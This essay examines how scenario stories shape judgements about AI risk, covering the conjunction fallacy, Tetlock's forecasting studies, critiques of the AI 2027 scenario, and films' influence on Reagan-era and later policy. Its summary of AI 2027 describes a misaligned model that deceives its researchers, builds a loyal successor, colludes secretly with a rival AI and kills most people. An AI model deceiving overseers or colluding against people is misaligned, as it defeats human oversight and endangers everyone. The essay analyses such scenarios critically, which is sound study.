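A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, such as "it will rain tomorrow and the trains will be late". It can't be more probable than any one of its parts:

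P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every rainy day with late trains is a rainy day, so rainy days with late trains can't outnumber rainy days, even if rain causes the delays. Likewise, the plot of *The Terminator* can't be more likely than "AI kills everyone", because it is only one of the ways that could happen.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people follow the rule. They told 142 students about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

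The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman gave another group the option "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement." Even then, 57 percent rated the feminist teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. Some psychologists still blame the wording, and the error is much less common when the question is about numbers of people rather than probabilities.

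Wording can't explain everything, though. In another experiment, students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they bet on came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

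Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee *to stop him talking to the police*, 50 percent did. The motive made the murder easier to believe, even though he could have killed the man for many other reasons. Writers of robot stories supply a motive for the same purpose. Skynet's fear of being switched off makes its war easier to follow, but the story then leaves out wars that start for other reasons.

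Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of an event in 1983. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14 percent. Another group gave both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break an average of 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. No forecaster saw both questions, so none could notice the contradiction.

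Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the forecasters had begun to answer an easier question, which was how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. A reader of an AI story can make the same mistake by judging how well each event follows from the last and forgetting to ask how likely the first event was.

They didn't want planners to give up scenarios, which can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. For example, anyone who gives a particular extinction story a 1 percent chance has to give extinction itself at least a 1 percent chance.

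### When experts imagine too much

Scenario planners write several stories to avoid being captured by one. But writing several can also distort people's judgement, as Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, found when he asked experts to forecast political and economic events over almost 20 years. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible answers the same probability. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

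Tetlock then put some of his experts through scenario exercises. One, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, was about whether Canada would break up. At first the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into many specific scenarios, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bad feeling. Their probabilities now added up to an average of 1.58, and the foxes' to 2.09. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the same average and adds that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

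This happens because each scenario is vivid while a person is thinking about it, and the other possibilities fade. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, LeCompte notes that the effect was stronger for specialists than for other well-informed people, for scenarios of change than for those in which things stay the same, and for more detailed scenarios. Someone who spends a weekend reading about engineered plagues, drone armies and machine economies is in much the same position as Tetlock's foxes.

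Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't undo the damage. A fox might start with a 0.8 chance that Canada holds together and a 0.2 chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the fox still gives 0.8 to holding together, but the probabilities for the different kinds of break-up now total 1.29. Dividing everything by the new total of 2.09 leaves only a 0.38 chance that Canada holds together. In the real exercise, this kind of adjustment reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs'.

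LeCompte acknowledges that the evidence on accuracy is thin. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously would look inaccurate. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if a few more people had voted for it, the foxes' forecasts might have looked good. But probabilities that add up to 2.09 instead of 1 are wrong whatever the result of the vote.

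Philip Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that experts are very good at asking questions and "imagining possible futures", but not at forecasting. That is a reason to use their scenarios as a list of things to check and to estimate the probabilities separately.

### Evidence from events that never happened

Tetlock's experts knew that their scenarios were hypothetical. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noticed that people often treat a film as though it were a historical case. He wrote about this in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now available on Read the Sequences.

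When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people would ask whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They didn't think the film was true, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date it gave for the war. But they spoke as if the war had happened on another planet and the only question was whether it would happen here. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. He once defended the power of brain implants by pointing out that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was weak only because he had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character didn't exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with what Vinge expected.

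A story is evidence about the future only if its author would have been less likely to write it had the future looked different. James Cameron needed a frightening enemy for his heroes whether or not AI was dangerous, so the existence of *The Terminator* is almost no evidence about the danger. For the same reason, a lack of stories about an outcome doesn't show that it is unlikely. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

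This is hard to dispute so far, but Yudkowsky goes further and objects to using fiction even as a starting point for discussion, because an author has to choose one course of events and can't write "I don't know". He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

He also argues that most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the possibilities worth considering. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2^100, about as likely as guessing 100 coin tosses correctly. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and the claim is worth discussing. Six more bits raise them to 16 to 1. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like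 *The Matrix*?" is treating the claim as worth discussing without the 98 bits of evidence needed to reach that point.

Fiction can still be a source of possibilities. Yudkowsky comes close to denying this, because he thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that they stop people using their own imaginations. But where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is any good. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and other chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. A reader could take from *R.U.R.* the idea that people might stop having children once machines do everything, then look for evidence in birth rates. Niall Ferguson's use of novels as a stock of sudden breaks is also legitimate, provided the reader can give reasons for taking a particular break seriously without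 mentioning the novel.

People can check only so many ideas, so a famous film can still lead them to neglect better ones. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) makes a similar complaint about those who worry about superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine that somebody describes all the nightmares that could follow from faster-than-light travel. Before long they want to ban the research and have forgotten about climate change. The comparison was more apt in 2014 than it is now. Known physics appears to forbid faster-than-light travel and nobody is close to building it, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people. Their efforts are a reason, independent of any film, to consider the possibility.

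### A chain of five ifs

Winfield had made a better-known argument a month earlier. Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster*, argued that an AI disaster needs a long series of things to go wrong. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the series in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, and it has five ifs:

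1. People build an AI equivalent to a human.
2. The AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". He is applying the conjunction rule, and he is right that five conditions are harder to meet than one. But the number of conditions alone doesn't show how improbable the result is. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the probability of meeting all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

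Each probability also has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. By the last step, people would be trying to unplug a superintelligence that is already gathering resources and may have copied itself elsewhere. Someone thinking of an ordinary computer, which is easy to unplug, might give their failure a probability of 0.01. With 0.5 for each of the other four steps, the chain comes to about 0.06 percent. If the right figure for the last step is 0.5, the chain is 50 times more likely. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. They might well, but today's computers are a poor guide to whether they would.

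Shermer adds that a failure at any point in the chain "would negate the apocalypse", but safety plans also depend on chains of steps. To pull the plug in time, people have to notice the problem, agree to act, and find a switch that still works. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, given the ones before it, the plan fails about 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27). Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to overrate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing.

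The biggest problem is that Winfield's chain describes only one route to disaster. An AI doesn't need to understand itself fully if human engineers or other AIs can improve it without that understanding. A person could use AI to design a plague without the AI improving itself or anyone failing to switch it off. In the machine economy that Critch and Tsimerman describe, people starve without any single AI escaping. If Winfield's route has a 3 percent chance, the total chance of disaster is at least 3 percent.

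Extra routes to extinction raise its probability only up to a limit, because many of them share steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and that it could then cause extinction in five independent ways, each with a probability of 10 percent. Each route then has a 5 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one happens is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^5), or about 20 percent. With a hundred such routes the total would approach 50 percent, but it could not exceed that, because every route depends on somebody building the superintelligence.

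Shermer also cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". People have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the success rate would be zero however great the danger had been.

### Many paths to one destination

Yudkowsky and Soares have to answer both objections, because they tell the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky had once warned against reasoning from stories. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to the book, they say the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, but after a few such choices the chance of that exact path is very low. They argue that the outcome can still be "more predictable than the pathway, because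 many paths lead to the same destination".

An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. If a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, almost everyone can predict who will win, though nobody can predict the twentieth move. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares regard the loss of control over superhuman AI as an "easy call" of this kind.

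For the comparison to hold, they would have to show at least three things. One is that blocking a path usually sends the AI down another path to the same end. The grandmaster wins because there is a good reply to nearly anything the beginner tries. The AI would likewise have to keep pursuing a goal harmful to people and stay ahead of their countermeasures. Listing more plans doesn't help the argument unless both conditions hold, and if they do, the details of Sable's plan hardly matter.

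They would also have to show that the paths to safety are less likely. There may be far more ways for a flight to crash than to land safely, but nearly all flights land safely. The number of bad endings someone can write shows very little about how likely a bad ending is. The supplement says that the book offers several options at various points in the story to show that none of them leads to a good outcome. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose those options, and a sceptic would have chosen others.

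Finally, the destination has to be extinction, rather than a loss of human control that people might survive.

The chess prediction also rests on millions of observed games between strong and weak players, whereas nobody has observed a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The claim that different scenarios would end the same way therefore depends on general arguments about goals and capabilities, which the story can illustrate but can't support.

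### *AI 2027* and its record

*AI 2027* is probably the most influential recent story of this kind, and unlike Sable's, it has dates that people can check. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking at each stage what would probably happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 role-playing exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had used a similar method in 2021 to write a year-by-year story in which he correctly predicted huge training runs and American export controls on AI chips. That is a respectable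 record, though readers remember the story partly because its predictions turned out well.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that writes software better than the best human programmers, and each generation helps build the next. In the autumn, researchers find evidence that the latest model, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been deceiving them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

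The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears falling behind China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor gains the trust of the government and the armed forces, and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers switch to models whose reasoning they can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people gains enormous power. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful result from the same beginning.

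*AI 2027* has two endings, and a single decision determines whether humanity goes extinct or survives. This fits poorly with the idea that all paths lead to the same outcome. The scenario describes a danger that people could still avoid quite late, which is a weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and easier to defend.

The title has caused some confusion about dates. When the authors published the story, 2027 was their *mode*, the single most likely year for AI to reach this level. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and some of the others' were later still. These views are consistent, just as the favourite in a ten-horse race is the most likely winner but will probably lose. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median to around 2030, and the group's new model,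 released that December, also gave later dates than the old one. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again.

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story, while most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on course. At that pace, the superhuman programmer that the story places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. They were grading their own work, but 65 percent is not a flattering result, and nobody can measure the accuracy of *The Terminator* this precisely.

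These grades cover only the opening of the story. As of December 2026, the superhuman programmer is still three months away in the story's timeline, and the misaligned Agent-4 and the deaths of 2030 come later. Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence about the ending, because someone who expects AI to improve quickly and turn out well would have made many of the same early predictions.

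The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal and examined the forecasting model that accompanied the story. The model tracked the length of the software tasks an AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first and however many follow it, comes to

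*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI could therefore handle tasks of unlimited length within 45 months. titotal pointed out that this happens almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on data about existing systems.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that progress would speed up. An AI that can manage a month-long project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, and an AI that could do everything a person can do would have no limit on task length. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the 10 percent figure that the forecast depended heavily on.

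Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the ending instead. In the race version, AI makes great advances in medicine and manufacturing, but people remain almost defenceless against a plague. Buterin expected the same advances to give them better air filters, faster detection of disease and more secure computers. A defender can answer that the misaligned AIs are running the laboratories and the armed forces by 2030, so they would also be running the defences. That answer works only if people have handed over all of their defences to AIs that are secretly cooperating, which is another condition that must hold for the story to come true.

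*AI 2027* is also open to the objection, suggested by Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, that its vivid detail makes it seem more probable than it is. Its authors reply that detail forces them to notice questions that a vague forecast would let them ignore, and gives critics something definite to attack. They offered prizes to people who wrote different scenarios. The exchange over the doubling times supports them, since titotal could find the weak assumption only because they had written it down. But some readers may come away feeling that they have seen the future, when even its authors thought the exact events they described were very unlikely.

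## Have such stories changed what governments and the public do?

A story can be poor evidence about the future and still lead people to prepare for it. David Brin's defence of dystopias depends on this, and politicians have sometimes said that a film influenced them. Their word isn't enough to show that it did, because a government may already have been working on a decision when its leader watched the film.

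The famous examples are also a biased sample, because nobody collects anecdotes about films that had no effect. Ronald Reagan watched more than 300 films at Camp David, the presidential retreat, during his eight years in office, and writers credit two of them with changing policy.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, that Reagan saw the film on Saturday 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think."

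Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed the first directive on computer security by any American president, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, set up a steering group of senior officials, and put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting government computers.

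Official papers fit Kaplan's account fairly well, though they don't mention the film. An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), comes with a note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan's film night, and its draft extended the old policy to computers.

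But Reagan's officials had other reasons to act that summer. According to NNSquad, an internet policy mailing list, young hackers from Milwaukee known as the 414s had broken into real computers, including some at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group to Stop Information* (1984) attributed the directive to intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was eavesdropping on communications about the space shuttle and other programmes. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, found that the directive followed the main recommendations of a House subcommittee. Reagan's question probably sped up and broadened a revision that officials would have made eventually.

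The film also drew on expert advice. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could move through the rest. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superiors not to make the project deal with security. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* later asked Ware whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some NORAD officers left a connection open so that they could work from home. Reagan was therefore hearing a warning that Ware had first given sixteen years earlier, and he paid attention because it came in a film.

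The safeguards achieved less than the anecdote suggests. Members of Congress objected to giving a secretive spy agency power over civilian computers, and Kaplan writes that the issue then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions brought it back under President Clinton, senior officials were shocked, and few if any remembered the directive. The film may have had a more lasting influence on Congress. Legislators watched it while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions*. News organisations had also been asking officials whether the plot could come true. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) quotes another scholar who called this a "media panic".

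*WarGames* also depicts a danger closer to the robot uprising. As Mandel recounts, the military in the film has found that missile crews hesitate to launch, so it takes them "out of the loop" and gives the job to a computer that can't tell a game from a war. Officials acted on the film's hacking threat, but neither the directive nor the 1986 law dealt with giving a computer control of missile launches.

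### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, and *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) at about 100 million.

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, makes the bold claim that the film's effects and aftermath made the world safer than it had been for decades, at least for a time. He connects this with the "Reagan reversal", a phrase from the title of a book by the political scientist Beth Fischer. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises her argument that the administration completely reversed its policy towards the Soviet Union in the ten weeks after a senior official's hostile speech on 31 October 1983.

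Reagan had watched a tape of the film three weeks before that speech. Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film often quote only this line, but he went on to write that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

Five weeks later, in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and said "we're going to take it over" as an argument for continuing current policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC right after the broadcast to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had always been based on that view.

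The same entry contains better clues to a change of mind. Reagan thought the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. He also described a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". The military had spent two years on that plan at his request, so he was worrying about nuclear war long before ABC sent him a tape. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a real attack. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) puts most weight on Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which many of his advisers disdained.

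Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and ordered faster research on his plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The film evidently moved him further in a direction he was already going.

The public reacted to the broadcast more calmly than almost anyone preparing for it had expected. Activists had organised viewing parties, conservatives had predicted hysteria, and doctors had cleared their diaries for distraught viewers, but the hotlines stayed mostly quiet. A George Washington University poll found no change in support for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and *Time* reported a poll in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose. Support for the freeze had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten Americans had backed it in 1982. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis,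 adds that the public's expectation of nuclear war had also peaked that year, well before the broadcast.

Opinions about policy may have been the wrong thing to measure. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more after the film and were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference, rated their chances of surviving a war lower, and had less desire to survive one. These results only partly support Brin's theory, because people who feel helpless are less likely to act on their intentions.

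Many of the effects appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak plausibly suggest that the publicity reached them anyway. But the Soviet Union also walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. A survey can't separate the effects of the film, the controversy and the news without a group of people who had missed all three.

### A vaccine order and an executive order

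The British health secretary Matt Hancock credited a film for a decision that may have saved lives. In Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), scientists produce a vaccine during a deadly pandemic, and people fight over who gets it first. *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him* (Grafton-Green, 2021) reports that Hancock said the film had taught him to expect huge demand, so he insisted on two doses for every adult and asked early for clinical advice on who should come first.

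The lesson is unusually specific, and the decision matches it. ITV News' *Covid* (2021) says that Hancock overruled advisers who wanted 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine and bought 100 million, enough to give two doses each to nearly all of Britain's roughly 53 million adults. BBC News' *Covid* put the total for all vaccines on order at 407 million doses.

The only evidence that the film mattered is Hancock's own account, and he qualified it at once. He told LBC it wasn't his primary source of advice, and The New European reports that he played it down again in another interview, saying he had consulted many sources. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, was suspicious of Hancock's motives and thought that praising the film spared him from talking about failures outside his own department.

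Canada, the United States and the European Union also ordered far more than one course of vaccine per person, partly because nobody knew in advance which vaccines would work. So a minister who had never seen *Contagion* might well have done the same. If seeing the film raised a minister's chance of placing such a large order from 80 to 90 percent, eight of every nine ministers who saw it and placed the order would have done so anyway. Showing the film to the whole cabinet would still have been worthwhile, because a vaccine shortage would have done so much harm.

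The connection between *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and American AI policy is much weaker. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Associated Press in Fortune, 2023).

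Two days later, an article in Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, though Reed hadn't said so. The version of the AP story on News 12 lists much else that Biden had seen by then, including fake images of himself and his dog and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his cabinet. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) places the order in the context of public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT. The White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights nine months before the film opened. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

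### Fear of the bomber

Niall Ferguson blames Britain's appeasement of Hitler partly on an exaggerated fear that German bombers could destroy London as thoroughly as H. G. Wells's Martians did.

Historians agree that the fear of bombing was real. Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and Harold Macmillan later wrote that people in 1938 had thought of air warfare much as people in the 1960s thought of nuclear war. Uri Bialer, in *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), argued that this fear shaped British policy throughout the 1930s. The fear was also badly exaggerated. Richard Titmuss, in the official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), described a pre-war planning estimate of 600,000 dead in the first 60 days. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

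It is less clear that fiction was to blame. Officials reached their estimate by taking the casualties per ton of bombs in the few German raids of the First World War and multiplying by the tonnage they expected. Wells had helped people picture the result, and the 1936 film *Things to Come*, which he wrote, shows bombers wrecking a city much like London. But a cabinet minister who read no fiction would have found equally frightening forecasts in government papers. Neville Chamberlain also had other reasons to avoid war, including a small army, a tight budget and dominions that didn't want to fight. Historians still disagree about how much each reason mattered.

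The same fear also led Britain to build the radar stations and fighter squadrons it badly needed in 1940. Since the exaggerated danger contributed to these defences as well as to a bad treaty, it is hard to say whether people would have been better off less frightened.

*The China Syndrome* (1979), which Brin counts as a success, may be a clearer case of harm. The thriller, about a nuclear plant accident, opened two weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and Overpeck describes how it became caught up in the protests that followed. The accident would have frightened people without the film. But if the film made Americans warier of nuclear power, it probably made them less safe, because coal kills far more people per unit of electricity. The film also gave an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*.

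### What experiments have found

An experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers choose at random who sees the story. In the first study in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris assigned 270 American adults to read and watch extracts from *The Hunger Games*, extracts from *Divergent*, or nothing. Both series are about young people who rebel against a cruel government. People who saw either set of extracts were about 8 percentage points more likely than those who saw nothing to say that radical acts such as violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified.

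In a later study, Jones and Paris compared *The Hunger Games* with violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films and found that violence on screen was not enough to explain the effect. The difference is large for such a brief exposure. But the participants answered soon afterwards, and an opinion about rebellion in general is very different from taking part in one. The experiment does support the idea that people absorb the remedy in a story along with the danger, and in *The Hunger Games* the remedy is to fight.

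Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a subject closer to the robot uprising in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films changed their views, because people who already dislike armed machines may be more likely to enjoy such films.

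In their experiment, Young and Carpenter reminded some respondents of science fiction before asking about the weapons. The reminder increased opposition mainly among people who had already watched a lot of it. This modest effect suggests that campaigners who mention *The Terminator* mostly strengthen opposition among people who know the film well. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of watching such films for years, because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with or without them.

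### Scenarios for people in power

Politicians and investors read recent AI scenarios within weeks of their publication online.

US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China wouldn't pause and that Americans would end up under Chinese-controlled AI. The same worry leads to disaster in the scenario's race ending.

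That February, before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that he wanted to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety. In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. There is no sign that *AI 2027* changed his policy, although the interview shows that he had thought about the problem the scenario describes.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* gives two later examples. One is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, which describes a future in which AI puts many office workers out of work. Gizmodo says it "caused stocks to dip". Share prices fall for many reasons, so a fall after publication is weak evidence that the story caused it. A better test would compare the share prices of companies that the story describes as victims with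 those of similar companies it leaves out, over the first few hours of trading. Even a clear result would show only that investors had sold some shares, which may protect them but does not help the office workers.

The second example, *Europe 2031*, has had a more political audience. Eight people from AI research, think tanks and investment wrote it, and it appeared by June 2026. According to its *Summary*, the story starts with Europe controlling 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and America 80 percent. Washington decides which "trusted partners" get new models first. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) describes the last step, in which the US vice president phones European leaders and demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. The EU gives in after the vice president threatens to cut off the computing power Europe depends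 on.

Gizmodo, citing the *Guardian*, says members of the European Parliament have read *Europe 2031* and that it has informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. That is a remarkable readership for a short story, but it doesn't show that the story changed policy. The EU had already announced a package on technological sovereignty, which *Europe 2031* dismisses as too little, too late.

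Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the authors want Europe to let American cloud companies build data centres there in return for guaranteed access. ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* reports that they also want special zones with faster planning and lighter regulation. One of them, Alex Petropoulos, argues that the world can build only so many data centres each year, and asks how many of those Europeans want in the United States.

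A reader could accept every danger in the story and still reject this advice. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that the story assumes a race that one country wins. If several powerful AI developers remain in business instead, Europe can bargain among them without becoming dependent on American companies. The critic also thinks the story's picture of European government is based more on viral posts than on how that government works. Readers absorbed in what will happen to the heroine can miss assumptions such as the race having a winner.

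### Working backwards

Gizmodo's writer complains more generally that readers take such stories for predictions, however honest the author is. He once published a book of hypothetical disasters and told readers not to base decisions on it, but they were frightened anyway and asked him for advice. He says the author of such a story starts with an apocalyptic ending and "works backwards", writing only the steps needed to get there.

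The *AI 2027* team can answer that they wrote their story forwards. That is a real difference in method but not a complete defence, since writers who discard several drafts also choose which one to keep. *Europe 2031* names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thanks the journalist Tom Chivers for turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story". This suggests that its team worked out the events before anyone added the characters, though they may still have known where they wanted the events to lead.

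Working backwards from a disaster can reveal weak points. Engineers who want to know how a reactor could explode begin with the explosion and trace the failures that could cause it, and the RAND team did much the same with extinction. Engineers then use records of how often valves and pumps fail to estimate the chance of an explosion. People who write AI scenarios have few such records, and most of their readers won't look for them.

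Gizmodo's writer concedes that these stories can "clear away mental fog", particularly when people already talk about a danger without having thought through how it would happen. He also mentions that Kim Stanley Robinson reportedly regrets seeming to endorse cryptocurrency as a climate remedy in a novel. Like *Europe 2031*, that novel presented readers with a policy as well as a story.

### Attention without an agreed remedy

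Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, are convinced that stories of catastrophe now influence policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have made AI companies test their models for catastrophic dangers. They fear that such efforts distract from harms AI is already causing.

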